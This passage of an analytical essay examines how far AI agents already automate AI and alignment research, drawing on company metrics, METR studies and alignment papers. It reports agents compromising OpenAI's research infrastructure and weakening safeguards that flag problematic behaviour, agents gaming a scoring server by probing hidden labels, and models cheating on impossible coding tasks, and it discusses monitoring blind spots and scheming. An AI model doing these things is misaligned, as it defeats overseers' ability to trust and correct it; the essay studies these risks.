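Some of the autonomy in that project came from earlier human work. The agents shared a collection of human-written notes, tested scripts and lessons from past debugging. An agent that follows a tested script needs no correction during the task, but someone may have corrected an earlier agent to get the script working. Counting interventions during a task leaves out that earlier help.

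Research planning has stayed mostly with people. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August, notably for help with technical problems and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

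People may be losing their advantage in generating ideas. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said humans had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that inspired it.

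Agents have also replaced some of the help researchers used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This help was also a form of human steering, and the collaboration phase for routine troubleshooting may already be over in that team's case.

### Counts from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

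Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, by Google DeepMind's count, AI had made 91.3% of the company's code changes by September. However, only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. Huxiu concludes that the other 88.1% still depended on people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts.

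The count doesn't fully support that conclusion. A change that took three rounds of instructions would not necessarily have failed without them. The researcher might have been correcting a serious mistake or requesting an extra feature they thought of after seeing the first version. The count may also overstate autonomy, because a change can be classed as fully autonomous after two rounds of human instructions. If DeepMind had allowed only one round, the share of fully autonomous changes would have been the same or lower.

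Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted each task by how long it would take a person, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

| Company | What it counted | Share |
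|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours that agents completed with no intervention, October | 46% |
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 4–8 hours that agents completed with no intervention, October | 35% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under supervision, August | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Merge requests with fewer than three rounds of human instructions, September | 11.9% |

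The three companies measured different things, so these shares don't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent as Google's. OpenAI counted only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's share also covers work that people kept for themselves. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that unaided, agents would be doing 23% of all the work alone, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Google's measure counts a one-line fix the same as a month of work. All three companies still found that people take part in most of the work.

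### Whether people improve on the AI alone

People and AI together now seem to do better at AI research than people alone. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate of the overall speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

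Earlier studies show how recently this changed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools. They had expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up software developers, but by then many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who avoided the newer trial, or withheld some of their tasks, were probably the ones who gained most from AI, so the measured benefit would have been too small.

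METR's earlier trial is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The programmers in METR's trial would probably also have given up something to keep their tools, even though the tools were slowing them down. Even if the answers to OpenAI's survey are accurate, they concern losing only some colleagues, and a team willing to lose 40% of its members might get nothing done without any of them.

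Fewer studies compare human-AI teams with the AI alone. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes an experiment in which AI improved skilled workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, but reduced it by an average of 19 percentage points on a task beyond its abilities. Both figures compare people who had AI with people who didn't, so they don't show whether the workers with AI did better than the AI would have alone or just copied its answers.

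In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two. Working together usually helped when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

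If the same pattern holds in research, human steering would start to do harm as AI improves, because people would overrule good decisions. A researcher who has corrected an agent successfully for a year might be slow to notice the change.

But most of those experiments were about decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a fake review, in which a person saw the AI's answer and chose whether to follow it. The combination did better in the few experiments on creating something, such as a text or an image. Research involves both deciding and creating. The experiments also predate today's agents, and most of them didn't let the human and the AI divide the work according to what each did best, as a researcher and an agent can.

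The success rates are good evidence that people still add something to whole research projects. Suppose a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours each, all of which must succeed. An agent that completes 46% of such tasks unaided would complete all five about 2% of the time (0.46⁵) if the outcomes are independent. Even at the 79% rate for monitoring, it would complete all five only 31% of the time. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do better, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days for each project, and experts still rejected both papers. A researcher who repairs two or three failed tasks can save the project.

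The same evidence is much weaker for single tasks. A person may add almost nothing to monitoring a training run but still be essential to the larger project. AI research as a whole is therefore probably in its collaboration phase, though some tasks within it may have already left that phase.

### Needed corrections, habits and rules

A researcher may intervene because the agent is about to fail, because checking is a habit, or because the company requires someone to approve the next step. Only the first kind improves the result, but all three can look the same in a usage log.

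Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks of four to eight hours. Agents complete 35 alone, as in OpenAI's October estimate, and another 40 after at least one intervention. People then intervened in 53% of the successes, which would fit OpenAI's September finding of more than half. They added 40 successes if every intervention rescued a failing agent, but none if the agents would have recovered each time. Their contribution could be negative if a few of the 25 failures happened because someone misdirected an agent that would otherwise have succeeded.

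Human involvement required by a rule is easiest to recognise when the agent stops to ask for approval. The Rundown AI describes an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the repair was good, the engineer's approval didn't improve it. If Anthropic removed the approval step, Claude would do a larger share of the work alone without being any more capable.

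Companies have good reasons for such rules. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. EconoTimes also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent can weaken safeguards and still complete its task, so a high success rate does not justify removing the people who watch for such behaviour.

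These safety checks may outlast the collaboration phase. According to Kahn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the main difficulty is automating AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than automating it at all. If OpenAI does keep people involved, its figures will show them taking part in research even after their corrections have stopped improving it.

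Habitual intervention is harder to detect, because the researcher may believe that each correction was necessary. In the projects that Liu, Qiu and colleagues ran, approval at every stage improved the papers much less than guidance at a few chosen points. Judged by the number of interventions, people would still have seemed to matter most in the projects with constant approval.

An AI company could test which human corrections an agent needs by copying the agent in the middle of a task, which is impossible with human staff. When a researcher sends a correction, the software would make two copies of the session. One copy would receive the correction, and the other would receive only an instruction to continue. Experts would later grade both results without knowing which was which. If the uncorrected copy usually did as well, most of the corrections were unnecessary.

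The experiment would not need to be large. Suppose that in 20% of cases only the corrected copy succeeds, and in 10% only the uncorrected copy does. About 230 copied sessions would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's researchers could probably supply that many within days, though the company would have to exclude tasks in which an uncorrected agent could damage shared systems.

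Repeating the experiment every few months would show whether human corrections were becoming less valuable. A fall in the number of interventions can't show that. The experiment would not measure the value of a person's choice of problem, because both copies would start from the same human request.

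## What this means for automating alignment research

Anthropic made a similar comparison in alignment research, giving some AI agents a human researcher's idea to start from and letting others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. However, automatic tests scored their work, and some of the most important questions in alignment have no such test. AI could therefore take over the work that can be scored automatically while the rest still depends on people.

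### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, so the strong model has to learn the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

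Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent could propose methods, train models and share findings with the others, while a separate server scored its predictions. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

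Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The comparison is uneven, because the agents could invent new methods while the two researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they could try many random seeds and keep whichever scored best.

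Some human direction still helped. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, the agents improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. But making the agents follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing hurt their performance, because they started full experiments before quickly checking whether an idea made sense.

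The agents' methods didn't always work in other settings. The best one also succeeded on mathematics and coding tasks, but another failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of questioning the model was too simple, so the method may work better than that result suggests.

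The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, without needing the teacher or the student. Some discovered the test's hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The agents needed little help with the research, but people still had to notice when a high score didn't reflect progress on the problem.

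### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study on its blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), omits "reliably" from its title. The study covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

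For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would fix a small open model. Each attempt could use one GPU for about half an hour. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. Scores from three to five benchmarks were combined with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

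For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all of the conversations with an AI auditor that invented new scenarios.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They took longer, 8.6 hours, on the four failures where at least one human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities.

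Chen and colleagues then tested human steering by comparing 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents with a human idea had to try it first, but could then change or abandon it. The two groups performed similarly. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different directions had helped in the weak-to-strong experiment. The newer model may have needed less guidance, or these failures may be easier to start on because so much has been published about them.

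Both groups read a survey of that published research, so the comparison can't show that agents would do well without human knowledge. In a single test on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. Almost all of their methods for sycophancy also built on one published approach. As in Go and protein folding, the evidence suggests that a human partner was unnecessary, but these agents, unlike the Go program, depended heavily on records of human work.

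Chen and colleagues don't treat their result as a fair contest between agents and people. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. If all the methods were equally good and random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 would score about eight points above average, while the best of four human ideas would score only about three points above average. Luck can't explain the improvement on the hidden benchmarks, but it could explain part of the agents' lead over people.

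The check for damage was also rather weak. Chen and colleagues report in the blog version that instruction following fell with all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

Before the agents started, people also chose the failures and the benchmarks, accepting each benchmark only after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers. The experiment shows that agents can search for a fix once someone has defined the problem and found a way to measure it, but not that they can do those first two jobs themselves.

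In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% in an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit, so the score probably overstates how well the Opus model would behave in use.

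### Who vouches for the test

*Automation collapse*, a post on automated safety research, explains why a good test score doesn't remove the need for human work. In one arrangement, people design a safety method and AI fills in the details. In another, AI designs the method and people only test the resulting models. The second seems much more automated, but the post argues that it needs the same human safety work as the first. If the tests are the only evidence that a model is safe, people must have good reason to think that an unsafe model would fail them.

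In the study of ten failures, someone would have to argue that a small model that does well on the deception benchmarks won't deceive people in ordinary use. The agents could run thousands more experiments on those benchmarks without strengthening that argument.

People could instead study the AI's method and its reasons for believing the method is safe. They would then depend less on the tests but would have to follow unfamiliar arguments and decide whether new kinds of experiment are valid. The post argues that people should examine an AI-designed safety scheme as thoroughly as one designed by humans. It doesn't deny that automation could make progress much faster.

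### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how this kind of examination could fail when the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging anything. The agents help estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

That estimate depends on *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test of success and where human judgement is also unreliable. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how well the results predict its behaviour in the world.

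Training can make errors on such tasks harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, 50 easy to spot and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the subtle ones, 50 in total. If training removes the kinds of mistake they caught, 5 easy and 45 subtle ones remain, and the next review finds only 9. The work has improved, but the number of mistakes found has fallen by 82% while the number missed has fallen by only 18%, from 50 to 41. Reviewers who judge the agent by the mistakes they find will therefore trust it far too much.

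Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under examination can learn what the test is for. And agents could produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

Shared blind spots also make a large body of evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose that a model initially seems 50% likely to be scheming, and ten papers then all conclude that it isn't. Each paper's method would miss scheming 30% of the time but would never report it in a harmless model. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. But if all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all miss scheming if that assumption were false, the chance falls only to about 1 in 11. Copies of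 one AI model are likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which.

The study of ten failures has a mild version of this problem. A monitor checked the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, made the final decision on each suspicious case, so it may have missed the same things the agents did.

The argument from undetected errors is hard to test. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models cheat more on harder tasks, including a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But people caught that cheating, so the evidence doesn't measure how many errors go unnoticed. The best reason to take the argument seriously is that a mistake could be very harmful. Later experiments expose bad results in most sciences, but people might discover that an alignment assessment was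 wrong only after they had released the model.

### What experiments can settle

Much of alignment research may not be this fuzzy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether it improves a number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge experiments and interpretations, and further experiments can prove them wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and often never agree.

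Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science. For example, researchers can test whether training a model not to write down bad intentions stops the bad behaviour or only hides it. They have some advantages over biologists because they can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Their experiments also often need less computing power than experiments aimed at making AI more capable.

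If AI could do this empirical work as well as the top experts, it could also test ways of supervising the conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields could try to reproduce those results with the model's help. A supervision method that led the physicists to the right answers might also help people judge alignment arguments they don't fully understand.

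Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly over how much fuzzy judgement goes into an ordinary experiment. An agent testing for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how realistic to make the test and how to interpret an ambiguous answer. Carlsmith thinks that more experiments can expose bad decisions of this kind, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that the later experiments will repeat them.

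A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay gives an example of what people can't check. If you ask an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea, you can judge whether any idea it names matters, but you can't easily tell whether it is right when it finds nothing missing. Carlsmith replies that research on AI capabilities has the same difficulty, so companies have a strong commercial reason to solve it. This is a fair answer for ordinary omissions, but companies have less reason to look for omissions that matter only for safety.

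Josh Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research* responds to a more basic worry, that people can't train AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves. Clymer proposes rewarding agents for how they reason, such as whether they change their minds in response to evidence and identify the important uncertainties. Graders would choose questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could then hide everything published after 2020 from the agents and test whether the agents discover the main findings of later years.

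This approach would move human judgement from the research to the training. People would teach agents how to investigate, then rely on them to do well on questions that nobody can grade. Clymer says it would work only if the agents aren't seriously misaligned to begin with and don't become so as their work gets harder.

Readers objected that the real danger is subtly flawed work that looks like good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, provided that human graders can recognise such mistakes during training. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that graders can do this on fuzzy tasks. The test with hidden results is more convincing, because it compares the agents with what happened rather than with a grader's opinion. But it can't cover a question that no one has answered yet, such as how a model far more capable than any before it will behave.

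### How the two kinds of research could separate

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, has better feedback than alignment research. A laboratory can train a model, measure its performance and try again if the result is poor, usually losing only time and money. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe. A failed attempt to align a very capable system could do serious harm before anyone can try again.

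If verifiers let capabilities research skip most of the collaboration phase, alignment research could still be partway through that phase. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in capabilities research ten times faster, but only 50% of the work in alignment research. By Amdahl's law, capabilities research would speed up by a factor of 5.3 and alignment research by a factor of 1.8.

The need for a collaborative phase matters for plans that depend on a late burst of automated work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes forecasts in which most alignment work happens in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. These forecasts assume that alignment research gets faster as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. The paper argues that structural barriers will instead hold the work back, and that progress depends on building institutions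 that can do it.

The example above gives that argument some support. If people still had to do half the work at their present speed, a critical year would produce at most two years' worth of alignment research, no matter how capable the agents were. If an organisation hadn't already decided who would check the results, or what evidence would justify delaying a release, it would have to spend part of that year deciding.

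Slow experiments could widen the gap further. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods in two days because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days. If each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to run 150 trials. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

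In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, published in March, Africa (2026) expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified alignment work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months. But Africa didn't expect AI to replace human judgement within 18 months in choosing research directions or turning a vague worry into a precise question. On this rough timeline, people would still be needed for at least six months after AI had taken over the experiments. Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence about choosing directions and framing questions, so that part of the forecast is mostly one researcher's judgement.

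The gap may also be smaller than all this suggests. Capabilities research has fuzzy tasks too, and OpenAI's researchers still do most of the high-level planning. Alignment experiments can also take very little compute. At half an hour each, 150 trials take 75 GPU-hours, only slightly more than the average machine-learning experiment that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected. Alignment research could even move faster than capabilities research when it targets failures that people already know how to measure. The danger is that a laboratory will see quick progress on those failures and assume that it is fixing the unmeasured ones just as quickly.

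Carlsmith accepts in the LessWrong discussion that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, no amount of effort on automated alignment will fully close the gap, and the only other way to narrow it is to slow capabilities work. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important even if alignment research is successfully automated.

### Narrowing the gap

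One way to speed up alignment research is to make more of it measurable. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that AI laboratories already use benchmarks to automate capabilities research, and that some companies sell them tasks for this purpose. The post calls for more benchmarks for safety research tasks, such as finding a model's hidden objective or making it resist jailbreaks. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, but they would have more time to do so.

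Building good benchmarks may be a bottleneck, though, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing could also do harm.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that laboratories should begin with what AI can already do. Hobbhahn distinguishes automating research, including the ideas, from automating a pipeline, a procedure people have already worked out. A laboratory could prepare a system that creates tests, attacks a model and monitors its behaviour. It could then improve the whole system by plugging in each new model on the day it is ready, so the safety team wouldn't have to spend the first few months after a release working out how to use the new model.

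Hobbhahn also recommends writing detailed research proposals in advance and choosing robust measures of success, so that people have an agreed standard for judging thousands of AI proposals. Hobbhahn expects very capable AI to make most of this preparation obsolete. It would still be worthwhile if it gave safety work a few months' head start, because each model could then help make its successor safer. Hobbhahn wrote the post in April 2025 and doubted then that AI could automate research itself. Anthropic's agents have since come up with successful methods of their own, so the case for preparing is stronger now.

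Laboratories could also record how alignment researchers work today. Reinforcement learning can't easily teach a skill that nobody can score, so the case for collaboration records is stronger for alignment than for mathematics or coding. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. The records might include why a researcher distrusted an impressive result, or which experiment they thought would change their mind. Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, but thinks it is an open question whether this would work with the available data.

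Jan Leike, one of the researchers on Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, takes a similar but more relaxed view in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike suggests that if research taste turns out to be the bottleneck, developers could create training data to improve it. They could also let models try many ideas, including uninteresting ones, then select the best findings and repeat them. This would work when good findings are easy to recognise, but it would help less with a safety assessment, where the difficulty is knowing which findings to believe.

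Recording experts' decisions to train models carries risks. Experts are unreliable on fuzzy tasks, so a model trained on their decisions could learn their mistakes and become better at producing work they approve of. Alignment experts also disagree about which research is good, so a laboratory that recorded only its own staff would teach its models one side of the argument. Thousands of agents trained on the same few people would share those people's blind spots.

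Records of good alignment researchers' work could also make AI better at capabilities research, since training on medical research plans improved a model's plans for machine learning. Capabilities research may gain more from the records than alignment research does if it has better feedback and more computing power. The records would also show how researchers catch models that misbehave, which developers might not want a future model to learn. AI agents already record their own dead ends, which Wen and colleagues recommend as training data for later agents.

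Some of these problems matter less if laboratories use the records to test AI rather than train it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent only the early notes, code and meeting records from a finished project, having it continue the work, and comparing its decisions with the original team's. Because the project is over, researchers could also see which of the team's decisions turned out to be wrong and whether the agent avoided them. The test needs projects that aren't in the model's training data and whose results people have had time to check, so the records for testing the AI systems of 2028 would have to come from work that alignment researchers are doing now.

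## How much warning a collaboration phase gives

How much time laboratories have for that preparation depends partly on the collaboration phase. The phase can serve as a warning, because people who watch AI take over one research task after another have reason to expect it to take over the rest. During the phase, an AI that can't yet run a whole project may also be able to help safety researchers by writing tests, looking for flaws or repeating experiments.

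### Notice and help

Notice that autonomous AI researchers are coming and AI help with safety work don't always come together. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 gives everyone notice but doesn't provide that help. A laboratory that secretly uses a strong model for a year can get a year of help without giving anyone else notice.

How much a collaboration phase helps safety research depends on how productive AI makes the researchers and how long the phase lasts. If AI makes them 25% more productive for two years, they do six extra months of work. If it makes them three times as productive for six months, they do twelve extra months of work. The shorter phase is better for safety research in this example, but it gives governments only a quarter of the time to react.

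In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) suggests that AI has already made researchers much more productive. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that estimate, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

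Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits, but surveys like this are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic showed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

Safety work benefits from AI help only if a laboratory directs that help there. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so much of it may have come from people rather than AI.

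Restricting other work doesn't automatically free resources for safety either. In August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

### Why a long phase can end with little notice

The time people have already spent in a collaboration phase is a poor guide to how much is left. In chess the phase lasted for years, and people still disagree by about a decade over when it ended. In mathematics, AI went from helping experts to producing a major proof unaided within months.

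Even OpenAI, which produced that proof, hadn't expected it so soon. In November 2025 it forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Six months later, its model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Before the October release of hundreds more results, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the mathematician Terence Tao, and one chapter of the interview is titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". That may still be true of the hardest problems, but most of the October results came from a single prompt.

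AI researchers have also underestimated how fast their own work would change. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Implementation did come first. But according to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research question, but it is part of the judgement that the eight researchers expected to stay with people until at least 2029.

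Reassurances from a company give little warning that autonomous AI researchers are close. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", which could be true throughout the collaboration phase, including its last month.

### An extrapolation from OpenAI's rates

OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete delegated tasks unaided allow a rough calculation of when the phase might end. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A straight line through those two points would reach 90% in 13 months and 100% three months later, which is unrealistic because the last few failures are usually the hardest to remove. A common solution is to extrapolate the log-odds, which rise without limit as the success rate *p* approaches 100%:

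log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The agents' log-odds of success rose from −1.21 to −0.16 in seven months, or about 0.15 a month. A 90% success rate has log-odds of 2.20, so at the same pace the agents would reach that rate about 16 months after October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, or about 0.18 a month in log-odds, which gives nearly the same date.

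| Unaided success rate | Date for 2–4 hour tasks | Date for 4–8 hour tasks | Chance of completing five such tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | August 2027 | September 2027 | 33% |
| 90% | February 2028 | January 2028 | 59% |
| 98% | January 2029 | November 2028 | 90% |

The last column assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently and that nobody fixes a failed one. Under those assumptions, a steady trend can produce a sudden change. The chance of completing a five-task project unaided would rise from 2% in October to about 50% fourteen months later.

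The dates for 90% are close to OpenAI's target of March 2028, but this is weak confirmation because the 90% threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 80% would move the date by about half a year, and 98% would move it by nearly a year. OpenAI also hasn't defined its automated researcher as an agent that completes 90% of half-day tasks.

The estimates for the two kinds of task come from the same agents, months and classifier, so neither can confirm the other. Each trend also has only two data points. Changes in what researchers delegate could move the projected dates in either direction. For example, if half of the rise in log-odds came from researchers delegating easier work, the agents would reach 90% on the shorter tasks in mid-2029.

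The rate may also level off. Some delegated tasks are impossible or too vague to complete, and if they make up a tenth of the total, no agent can exceed 90%. A classifier that mistakes one success in ten for a failure would also cap the measured rate at 90%. These problems matter more as agents improve, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

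Figures from Naam suggest that the dates in the table are too early. They imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. For the agents to reach 80% on three-hour tasks by August 2027, that length would have to double every 2.6 months, faster than even the benchmark trend.

If the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads keeps rising as it did between February and August, the same log-odds method applied to Anthropic's figures would put it at 90% by February 2027, a year before the OpenAI date. But people supervise this work, so even 90% would not mean that Anthropic could do without its researchers.

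All these calculations also use task length as a proxy for judgement. Agents might complete nearly every half-day task while people still decide which tasks are worth doing, in which case the collaboration phase would continue.

### Forecasts from a few months to fourteen years

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. A laboratory mainly wants a training method that measurably works and doesn't need a new theory to explain why, so an agent could make a lot of progress by persistently combining known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a researcher friend thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

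The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This is a good answer for problems that someone has already defined, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker when experiments are expensive.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects people to be needed for much longer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. This would mean AI finding ways to use a fixed supply of computing power so much more efficiently that a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil's median date for full automation, which may include much more than AI research, is 2040. Erdil still expects impressive systems next year, including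 AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed.

Patel's forecast implies that AI could be working alone two years or less after it starts giving substantial help. Erdil's implies that AI could help for another 14 years before people become unnecessary. That longer period would give safety researchers far more help from AI and give governments time to respond to what they saw.

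Several other forecasts are closer to Patel's:

- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.
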